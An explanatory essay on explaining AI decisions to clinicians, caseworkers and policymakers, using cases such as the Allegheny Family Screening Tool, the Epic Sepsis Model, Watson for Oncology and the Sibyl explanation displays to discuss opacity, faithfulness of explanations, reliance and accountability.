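# Explaining AI decisions to clinicians, policymakers and other non-expert operators

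## What makes an AI system a black box to the person using it?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why an AI system produced a particular output. Many of the people who need such explanations are operators, such as doctors, caseworkers, judges and officials, who use a system's output to make or support a decision without being experts in how the system works. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) describes them as people with no training in machine learning who use its predictions to do their own jobs. Their lack of expertise is limited to the AI system, so a doctor may know far more about pneumonia than anyone who wrote the software and still have no idea how it produced its output.

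A hospital doctor deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient from the emergency department might use a program that reads the patient's record and displays an estimate of the risk of death. The estimate is one factor in the doctor's decision. Rich Caruana and colleagues built models for this kind of prediction in 2015, and Hatherley (2023) discusses the case at length in *Data over dialogue*.

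A call screener in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handles reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The screener checks the names against county records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that gives the reported family a score from 1 to 20. The screener and a supervisor then decide whether to send an investigator. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. Supervisors can override that choice and regularly do.

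### How a model turns past cases into a number

In older software a programmer wrote the rules, and anyone who could read the code could find the rule behind a given result. A machine-learning model gets its rules from past cases instead. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the second version of Allegheny County's tool was built. The developers started with 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated after a report made between 2010 and 2014. Each record held 451 facts about the child, the family, the report and the alleged perpetrator. It also showed whether the child went into court-ordered care outside the home within two years, which was the outcome the model was to predict.

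A fitting procedure then searched for weights, numbers that fix how far each fact pushes the prediction up or down, until the predictions matched the known outcomes as closely as it could make them. It dropped the facts that added little and kept 126. Among them were whether the child was under a year old, how many reports had named the child in the past 90 days, and how many months a parent had spent in the county jail in the past year. For a new report the calculation is a sum:

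w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₆x₁₂₆

Each x is a fact about the case, each w is its weight, and w₀ is a constant. The software ranks the result against other cases and cuts the ranking into twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. The score is therefore a rank, not a percentage. In the developers' test data, about 55% of reports with a score of 20 ended in a removal within two years. If a report names several children, the screener sees the highest score among them.

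The developers tested the model's accuracy on 13,577 records that they had held back when fitting it, comparing the model's scores with what had happened to the children. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in removal has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not. Random guessing would give 50%, and the model reached 76%. This test doesn't require looking at the model's weights. Vaithianathan and colleagues ran the same test on a random forest, a model that combined 500 branching sequences of questions, and got almost the same figure.

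The test data must be independent of the data used to fit the model. The first version's published AUC was too high because siblings appeared in both the fitting and test data. Even a test on independent data doesn't show whether a model is right for good reasons. Chromik describes an experiment in which a model seemed to tell wolves from dogs in photographs, until an explanation method revealed that it was relying on whether there was snow in the background.

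Accuracy is also always measured against a particular target. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool's score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But Version 2 was trained to predict removal from the home, which is a court's decision and only a stand-in for harm. Its developers knew of the problem and checked the scores against hospital records. The odds of a hospital or emergency visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. That is somewhat reassuring, but a screener who reads the score as the probability of harm is still misreading it.

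### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

A system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. This can happen for quite different reasons, which Hatherley divides in the way the researcher Jenna Burrell proposed in 2016.

One reason is that the owner keeps the training data, the algorithm or other components secret, usually to stay ahead of competitors and occasionally to hide something unethical or illegal. If a hospital buys a risk model on these terms, even statisticians on its staff who could understand the model can't examine the parts that are withheld.

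An AI system can also be a black box because the user lacks the training to understand it. Hatherley compares this to a motorist who opens the bonnet and looks at the engine. A mechanic would understand the engine, but the motorist does not, even though all of it is visible.

The last reason is complexity. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that diagnostic models often contain millions of weights, far more than anyone can hold in mind. Examining these weights would not tell a doctor, or even the model's designers, why the model produced a diagnosis.

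The Allegheny tool shows that a system can be opaque to its users even when its workings are available to the public. The developers of version 2 published the list of 126 facts it used, and the county offered the weights to anyone who asked, so a statistician could have understood how it added up the score. Yet the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners interviewed by Anna Kawakami and colleagues for a study published in 2022 did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. They had attended training on the tool, and one of them asked a researcher to explain it. (The county had moved to a third version by then, so the comparison is loose.) *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper that concentrates on military AI, argues that opacity depends on the user as well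 as the system, and that a system people could understand in principle may stay opaque in practice.

An explanation can fix opacity that comes from the operator's lack of training, because somebody can follow the calculation and put it into words that a screener can use. If the system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, the owner has to disclose how it works, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. A secretive owner's explanation may be accurate, but the operator has no way to check it.

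Complexity is the hardest source of opacity to overcome. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) groups it with lack of training as a source that explanations can address. That seems right if "address" means "reduce", because when no person can follow the full calculation, any explanation an operator can follow is a simplification. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates avoidable opacity, such as secrecy and poor documentation, which institutions should remove, from the opacity built into complex models, which they can only manage. It proposes measures such as role-specific explanations and formal accountability rules.

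### What an explanation explains, and whether it is true

One way around the problem is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form that a person can follow its calculation directly. Version 2 of the Allegheny tool roughly qualifies, because an analyst with the weights and a few hours could work out exactly why a family scored 17. But the sum has 126 terms, so hardly anyone could do this during a phone call. Interpretability therefore depends partly on who is reading the model and how much time they have. The developers also tried a model made of 1,000 linked trees. They judged that model and the random forest the hardest to put into use, because errors in such complex algorithms are difficult to track down.

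For models like these, or for the neural networks common in medical imaging, an operator has to make do with a post-hoc explanation. A separate method produces this explanation after the model has given its output, for instance by working out which inputs mattered most. It doesn't make the model itself any more readable.

Either sort of account can cover one output or the whole model, and people in different jobs want different ones. The screener with a family's file open wants to know why this family scored 17. The county official deciding whether to renew the tool wants to know what drives scores in general, and whether that makes sense. Researchers call the first a local explanation and the second a global one. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* notes that timing matters too, because before a decision one can normally explain only the general mechanism. Afterwards,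 one can also give the reasons for the particular result.

An explanation may also be false. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computed, while its plausibility is the degree to which it sounds right to its reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all, and the reader will have difficulty noticing because reading an explanation only lets them judge its plausibility.

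Some of the Allegheny screeners, who had little information about the score, reran the tool with slightly altered data to see what changed. Several post-hoc methods do more or less the same thing automatically. The screeners came away with theories about how the tool worked, and some were inaccurate, though presumably each sounded right to the person who held it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations can never be wholly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them worthless. They observe that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they arrived at a judgement, and that other people rely on those experts anyway. Rudin's argument shows that an explanation of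 a complex model must leave something out, but not how much, or whether the missing part would have mattered to the doctor.

### Trust and reliance

An operator who cannot follow a system's calculation still has to decide what to do with the result. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and warns against treating a measure of trust as a measure of how well people use that advice.

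Two 2019 publications from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services give figures for trust and reliance. Half of the call screeners surveyed for *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* had confidence in the tool's ability to assess risk accurately. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports that, between December 2016 and November 2018, staff went along with 61% of the tool's default decisions to investigate. The trust figure counts people and the reliance figure counts referrals, and neither could have been worked out from the other.

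An operator's attitude to a tool can also conflict with their behaviour. Some of the screeners in the 2022 interviews felt pressure to follow the score or wanted to avoid the extra work of disagreeing, so they may well have relied on a tool they did not much trust. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found something like the reverse in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers did not object in principle to algorithmic scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones, but they ignored the middle of the range and seldom changed a decision to fit a score.

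Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The pneumonia model that Caruana's team studied had learned to class patients with asthma as low-risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A doctor who sent such a patient home because of the score would be over-relying on it. Under-reliance means overriding the AI when it is right. For example, a screener might dismiss a report because the allegation sounds minor, even though the high score correctly reflects a dangerous history. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that older research on automation called these two failures misuse and disuse.

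Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence, and it is one cause of over-reliance. The doctor who never asks about asthma because the score is low shows automation bias, even if the patient turns out not to have asthma.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following a very accurate system every time does not qualify, because the operator is not telling good advice from bad. Screeners in Allegheny came closer during the tool's first year, when a fault made it display some incorrect scores. Their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, according to a 2020 analysis by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues. Nearly all definitions of appropriate reliance depend on somebody being able to say whether the advice was right.

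It is often possible to tell whether a diagnosis was wrong, but this is less clear with a risk score. About 45% of the referrals that scored 20 in the Allegheny test data did not lead to a removal. That does not make those scores mistakes, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 55% chance of rain. The faulty scores were wrong because they differed from what the model had computed. A screener looking at a single family's score may have no way of knowing, then or later, whether following it was over-reliance.

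## What goes wrong when an accurate analysis cannot be explained?

An accurate system can still lead to bad decisions when the people using it can't tell what its answers are based on. They may ignore a correct warning, or stop checking and accept a wrong one. A rule that endangers a small group of patients may go unnoticed because the system does well on average. And after a mistake, the operator may have to answer for a decision that nobody can explain. Five well-known cases illustrate these problems, though bad data, missing tests and institutional failures usually caused more of the harm than opacity did, and at least two of the systems had never been shown to be accurate.

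### Warnings that staff ignore

A hospital nurse sees an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the alert gives no reason, the nurse has to search the patient's chart to decide whether to act on it. Most of these searches find nothing new, so after a few weeks the nurse starts closing alerts unread, including the correct ones.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues later checked its scores against outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, whereas Epic had reported 76–83%. The model flagged 6,971 patients, 843 of whom had sepsis, and missed another 1,709 who had it.

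In 183 of the cases the Epic Sepsis Model caught, clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's argument that staff might have missed these patients without the model. That's a fair point, but only about one in 38 flagged patients was someone for whom the alert could have given staff information they needed. A nurse who learned to ignore the alerts was responding sensibly to that rate, with bad results for the one patient in 38 whom an alert could have helped.

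*End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with five doctors and five nurses in Chicago who used the model. The clinicians complained that alerts didn't make clear what had triggered them, which made it hard for nurses to discuss a case with doctors. But they mostly dismissed alerts for other reasons: the alert contradicted their own assessment, the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, or they were busy with something urgent. Ten people at one hospital is a small sample, but the interviews suggest that the lack of explanation was a secondary cause of dismissed alerts.

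The larger problem was how Epic had built the model. Singh explains that its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as an input. If an alert had named a recent antibiotic order as its main reason, the nurse would have seen at once that a doctor had already acted. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic says that the full formula was available to administrators. If that is right, hospital managers could have discovered the antibiotic input themselves.

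The first version was a weighted sum, much like the Allegheny tool. In 2022 Epic released a second version that combines many decision trees and is harder to read. Wong and colleagues tested both on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and the new version was more accurate, with an AUC of 82–92% compared with 65–84% for the old one. It still produced many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

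Patients may die when clinicians ignore an accurate alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, in which hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the alert. A third system, COMPOSER, shows nurses the main factors behind each score, and they dismissed only 5.9% of its alerts over five months. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* describes the displayed factors as an essential step towards alerts that clinicians can understand, but it links the low dismissal rate to a standard set of responses that the developers had worked out with people from several disciplines. This was probably vital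 in winning the nurses over. The dismissal rate therefore doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Advice that operators stop checking

A doctor who doesn't know the reasons for a recommendation has to work through the case from scratch to check it. That takes about as long as working without the software, so a busy doctor has a good reason to skip the check, especially if the system has usually been right.

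IBM's Watson for Oncology showed its recommended cancer treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, and it listed journal articles in support. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health-news site STAT, found that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained the system to reproduce their own treatment preferences. The recommendations did not come from the articles, which a separate search supplied. Some users did not know this, including a senior doctor at a Florida hospital who told patients that using Watson was like a worldwide consultation.

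STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described an IBM executive's internal presentations. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented patients, 635 of them for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. In one case, Watson recommended bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was part of a system test and that no real patient had received the advice. The documents did not mention any harm to patients.

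The Watson case shows conditions in which doctors might follow a system blindly, but it gives weaker evidence that they did. Hospitals with fewer specialists relied on Watson more, and were presumably the least able to spot a bad recommendation. Doctors elsewhere did check its advice. In a Danish study, Watson agreed with the local oncologists in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The system was opaque mostly because of how IBM described it, rather than because it was complex. A line on the screen saying that the advice reflected the preferences of a few New York doctors would have cleared up much of the confusion. Doctors still would not have known whether the advice was good, because IBM had run no clinical trial.

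Clearer evidence comes from Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) recounts that the tools regularly disagreed with the radiologists. In one department, the radiologists investigated these disagreements. In the other two, they either accepted or dismissed the tool's result without investigating it, so the lack of reasons was associated with both over-reliance and under-reliance.

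Hanhart and Zohar trace the difference to the images. A radiologist reading a chest CT can scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans, whereas a single hand X-ray offers almost nothing to check the AI's result against. All three departments had opaque tools, so opacity alone can't explain why some radiologists stopped checking. Access to independent evidence seems to have mattered more.

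### Dangerous rules behind good averages

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their AUC was 86%, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum.

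One of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A doctor who sent them home on the model's advice would have deprived them of that treatment.

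The usual accuracy test would not have caught this, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Their low death rate would have confirmed the model's prediction. Correcting the rule could have slightly lowered the model's score on that test.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too, and knew several ways to remove it. They were more worried about similar rules they had not thought of. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have classed them as low-risk for the same reason. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma rule but let them correct it by changing one weight.

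The worry was reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, it showed the asthma pattern again, and it also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. They suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too. The error here came from the data, and it would have stayed hidden in an opaque model. The project never used the neural networks on patients, so no one was harmed, but it had to give up its most accurate models.

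In the second case, the hidden error affected patients. US health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose people for programmes that give extra care to those with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

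The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

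The choice of target caused this bias. The algorithm predicted cost in place of need, much as the Allegheny tool's developers had to predict removals from home in place of harm. A doctor who knew that the score predicted cost might have seen the problem without understanding anything else about the algorithm. An explanation of one patient's score would probably have been less useful, because it would have listed past costs and diagnoses, which look like sensible signs of need.

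Obermeyer's team found the bias by comparing thousands of patients, which was possible because they had the inputs, the target and the health outcomes. Companies rarely give outsiders this information, and that secrecy helped the error persist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge how a model performs across a population. A good explanation with each alert wouldn't enable them to do so.

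### Who answers for the decision?

People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and understood what they were doing. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that clinical AI weakens both conditions, because clinicians have less control over the system's decisions and know less about how it reaches them.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error over more than a decade and ordered them to repay their benefits. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to help choose which applications its staff should examine. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that staff received the high-risk applications with no information about why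 the scores were high. Officials could not explain the scores, and parents had no stated reason to rebut.

Even so, opacity was a fairly small part of the scandal. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. Many parents also came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, in which the model played no part. Explaining the scores might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but the all-or-nothing repayment rule would still have ruined families. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

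*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026, *Frontiers in Digital Health*) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for gaps in assigning and carrying out responsibility for designing, buying, validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. In Agyei's sense, a vacuum can exist even where laws apply. For instance, a hospital could be legally liable for an AI system's mistakes while nobody on its staff is assigned to track its error rate. The article's examples include Watson, the Epic model and the cost-based algorithm.

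This definition does not require a black box. Hospitals used the first Epic model for years before anyone tested it independently, although its formula was simple and, according to Epic, available to hospital administrators. Opacity makes such a gap worse because it is harder to tell after a mistake whether the data, the model or the way staff used it was at fault. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, another 2026 review, cites 12 missed cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, for which responsibility remained unclear.

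The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation. Automation takes over most of the work but leaves a person formally in charge. When it fails, that person is the last one who could have stepped in, and so the easiest to blame. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automated flying had left them little practice in flying manually.

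Medical policy seems to put doctors in the same role. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors. The policy holds physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI, but accepts that they may be unable to explain how the AI reached its recommendation. A doctor who can't explain the recommendation will struggle to show that the software was at fault. The Dutch case fits Elish's account less well, because for years the parents were blamed rather than the caseworkers.

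One objection is that professionals have always answered for things they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, act on laboratory tests they could not perform, and rely on radiologists who can't always say why a shadow looks malignant. Hanhart and Zohar accept much of this but see three differences with AI. First, a doctor can question a colleague and hold them to account. Second, a colleague's mistakes are scattered, while a model repeats the same mistake for a whole group of patients wherever hospitals use it. Third, a model's accuracy across a population doesn't show that it is right about a particular patient.

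The first difference separates AI from colleagues but not from drugs, which no one can question either. The other two apply to drugs as well: a side effect can harm the same kind of patient everywhere, and a trial result is an average. Whether good testing could therefore replace explanation is a larger dispute. For blame, the comparison with drugs works only if someone else has done the testing. A doctor who prescribes an approved drug is responsible for giving it to the right patient at the right dose, but not for testing it, because the manufacturer had to do that and a regulator had to review the results. No independent body had done anything equivalent when hospitals started using Watson and the first Epic model, so their doctors and nurses were taking on that responsibility too.

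## What do clinicians and public officials need to know about an AI's output?

People who are responsible for decisions made with AI need enough information to spot a bad output and to act sensibly on a good one. Researchers have mostly tried to find out what that information is by interviewing small groups of users and watching them try prototypes. These studies show what people ask for, which isn't necessarily what would improve their decisions.

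### What clinicians ask for

Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed Mingels's 2024 interviews in the Netherlands with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. Mingels asked the clinicians what they would ideally want to know about an AI system, and the experts what they thought clinicians should know. The experts mostly named technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to fit the output into their work and how to act on it, and the details varied with their role and clinical setting. A doctor can't tell from an AUC of 85%, for instance, whether a particular patient's score is a reason to order a scan.

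The clinicians largely relied on institutions to make sure a system could be trusted. They also reported little legal or organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong. Leaving the checks to hospitals is reasonable if hospitals do them, but they may not, as with the first Epic sepsis model.

For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. Each tried a prototype that showed three hypothetical patients with a low, medium or high risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment is no longer suppressing the virus. Another view listed the factors behind the risk level. The participants thought aloud as they used the prototype, then filled in a survey and gave a long interview.

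The clinicians mostly wanted an explanation when the AI disagreed with their own judgement. One said they probably wouldn't click for more detail if the two matched. Skipping the explanation in those cases saves time, but a clinician and a model can both be wrong about the same patient. A clinician who wrongly thinks a patient is safe, and then sees a low risk score, has no reason to look further.

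The participants looked first for the viral load and the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, because they already used these to judge how a patient was doing. Many then asked about housing, insurance and family support. The model had no data on housing or income. Clinicians need to know this because, if a patient has just lost their home, the clinician should treat the risk as higher than the score only if the score doesn't already take housing into account.

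Several participants said that a risk score alone was of little use because they could judge the risk themselves from the viral load. They wanted help with the next step. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would fix that first. But a list of factors shows what raised the model's estimate, which may not be what is causing the problem. Patients without transport may miss doses for other reasons related to poverty, in which case arranging lifts to the clinic would change little.

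The prototype limits what we can conclude from these reactions. Wu and colleagues set the three risk levels by hand and told the participants so. The explanation view also contained raw software output, with variable names that clinicians might not recognise, so some of the demand for clearer explanations may have been a response to that screen.

### Five uses for explanations in public agencies

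Public agencies use AI for many of the same purposes as hospitals, such as deciding who needs help first. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations to identify who needs an explanation and why. It illustrates five uses for explanations with a system that predicts which police officers are most likely to be involved in an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, over the next year. The department can then offer those officers counselling, training or different duties.

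Developers need explanations for debugging. For example, a department may take a long time to rule on whether an incident was justified. If that ruling is accidentally included in the data used for prediction, the model will look accurate only because its inputs contain the answer. A list of the most influential inputs or an explanation of a single suspicious prediction could expose the mistake.

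The senior police officer who decides whether to adopt the system needs a global explanation in terms that a police officer would use. For example, it could refer to "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", but not to "positive first principal component of the arrest code", which is a statistical blend of several pieces of data.

Once the system is running, the internal affairs staff have to decide whether to act on each warning. They need a local explanation, meaning an explanation of that particular warning, to help them recognise when the model is wrong. The usual choice is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Amarasinghe and colleagues think staff may also need context, such as how the model behaved in similar cases.

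Recognising a model's errors matters most when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose 5% of homes contain dangerous lead, and 30% of the homes a model flags do. Inspectors who follow the model will find dangerous lead six times as often as they would by choosing homes at random, but 70% of the homes they inspect will still have none. An explanation is valuable here if it helps inspectors identify those homes and skip them.

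The same staff must also choose how to intervene. If an officer's score is high mainly because of a run of stressful call-outs, quieter duties may help more than retraining. The HIV clinicians wanted explanations for a similar purpose, and both groups risk mistaking a factor in the model for a cause. Amarasinghe and colleagues knew of no study that had tested explanations for choosing interventions in public administration.

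Lastly, the officer whom the system flags may want to challenge the score or lower it. To challenge it, the officer needs to know the reasons for the score, so that they can point out errors in the data. Lowering it requires a counterfactual explanation, which is a description of what would have to change in the input for the output to be different. The change must be one the person can make, so somebody refused a loan could be told to reduce their debts but not to become younger.

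The operator decides only whether and how to intervene. An explanation designed for another use may not help with those decisions. For example, a list of the model's most important inputs could help a developer find a fault, but internal affairs couldn't use it to determine whether the warning about one officer was a false alarm. Amarasinghe and colleagues reviewed the evidence for each use and gave no method their top rating, which required a well-designed test in which real users did a real task and got better results.

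### Call screeners and the Sibyl tool

The most detailed fieldwork with operators in a public agency comes from child-welfare screening. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had also led the development of the Allegheny tool. Like that tool, the Colorado model was a weighted sum, in this case of 461 facts, with the same target and 1-to-20 scale.

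Teams of screeners in the county discuss most referrals for five to ten minutes. They spend much of that time weighing risk factors, such as an adult's criminal record, against protective factors, such as a trusted adult in the child's life. In a trial session, three teams reviewed real past referrals with the score but no explanation. When the score clashed with their own view, they sometimes ignored it and sometimes guessed at the reasons for it. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. The screeners also worried that people might look at the number and stop thinking.

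Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays to accompany the score. Thirteen screeners tried four of the displays in a total of 73 case reviews, which combined real referral descriptions with simulated data.

| Display | What it showed | Reviews in which screeners called it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% |
| Factor Distributions | What past cases with a given score looked like, and how many ended in removal | 20.5% |
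| Sandbox | How the score would change if some of the facts were different | 16.4% |
| Factor Importance | Which factors mattered most to the model in general | 0% |
| Similar Cases | The histories of past cases that resembled this one | Not tested |

A feature attribution was the clear favourite. It matched the screeners' existing practice of listing risk and protective factors side by side. It was also the page that opened by default, which may have increased its lead.

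Similar Cases was an example-based explanation that showed past cases resembling the present one. The researchers left it out of the test because the screeners objected to it. Their profession discourages judging one family by what happened to another, since this can introduce bias or produce self-fulfilling prophecies. The screeners thought the Sandbox display would be useful when supervisors review past decisions, and the Factor Importance display would be useful in training. A low score in the table may therefore mean only that a display didn't help someone who had ten minutes to decide.

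Much of the remaining work was on wording. Data scientists call a factor's contribution "positive" when it raises the score, but to a screener a higher risk is bad news, so the display used "risk factors" and "protective factors". The final version also replaced entries such as "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". It showed ten factors unless the user asked for more, whereas the first version listed all 400-plus.

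Some confusion came from the model itself. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a score, and couldn't see how missing dates protected a child. The model was a weighted sum, which is about as simple as these models get, and the display may have described it correctly, but the factor made no sense as a reason. Zytek and colleagues concluded that for such users, understandable factors may matter more than a simple model. They also noticed that the screeners wanted to learn about the family and had almost no interest in the model. A feature attribution describes only the model, so a screener who takes it as facts about the family misreads it.

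When the researchers asked screeners what had made them trust the score more or less, the most common reason for trusting it was that it agreed with their own view. Agreement is a poor guide, because the score is supposed to help when a screener has missed something, and in those cases it will disagree with them. The screeners liked feature attributions, but the study didn't measure whether the displays led to better decisions for children, and it couldn't have done so with simulated data.

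### Policymakers who decide for a whole population

A screener acts on a prediction about one child, but a minister considering raising the school-leaving age needs to know how the change would affect a whole population. Some researchers now use machine learning to answer such causal questions, estimating how much a policy changes people's lives and who benefits most. In *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) knew of only one government that had used these methods, in a study of student wellbeing in the Australian Capital Territory, so there is little practical experience of explaining the results to officials.

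The effect of an extra year of education on one person's income is a difference between two numbers:

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Yᵢ(1) is what person i earns with the extra year, and Yᵢ(0) is what the same person earns without it. Nobody can observe both, so there is no record of true effects to check a causal estimate against. The Allegheny developers, by contrast, could check their scores against what later happened to the children. The accuracy of a causal estimate depends on assumptions, so the policymaker needs to know what they are.

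Rehill and Biddle worked through an example with data on 15,360 people from an Australian household survey. They used a causal forest, which works in two stages. First, two models predict each person's education and income from their background, and the method keeps only the part of each that the background doesn't predict. Then a large set of decision trees, 50,000 in this case, finds people who seem to gain similar amounts from education and averages over them. They found that an extra year of education raised income by $5,753 on average, with a standard error of $316.

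That figure is an average over extra years of education at every level, including university. Raising the school leaving age would add a year of school for teenagers who wanted to leave, and their gain could be larger or smaller than the average. A minister who saw only the figure might mistake it for a forecast of the policy's effect.

The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $5,130 to $6,370. This range covers only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. It assumes that the 34 background variables in the model, most of them about the person's family, capture everything that affects both education and income. Rehill and Biddle say that the survey probably lacks important ones. If ambitious people stay in education longer and would have earned more anyway, the estimate is too high, and the range doesn't account for that error. Explaining this assumption to a policymaker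 is more useful than reporting the estimate to another decimal place.

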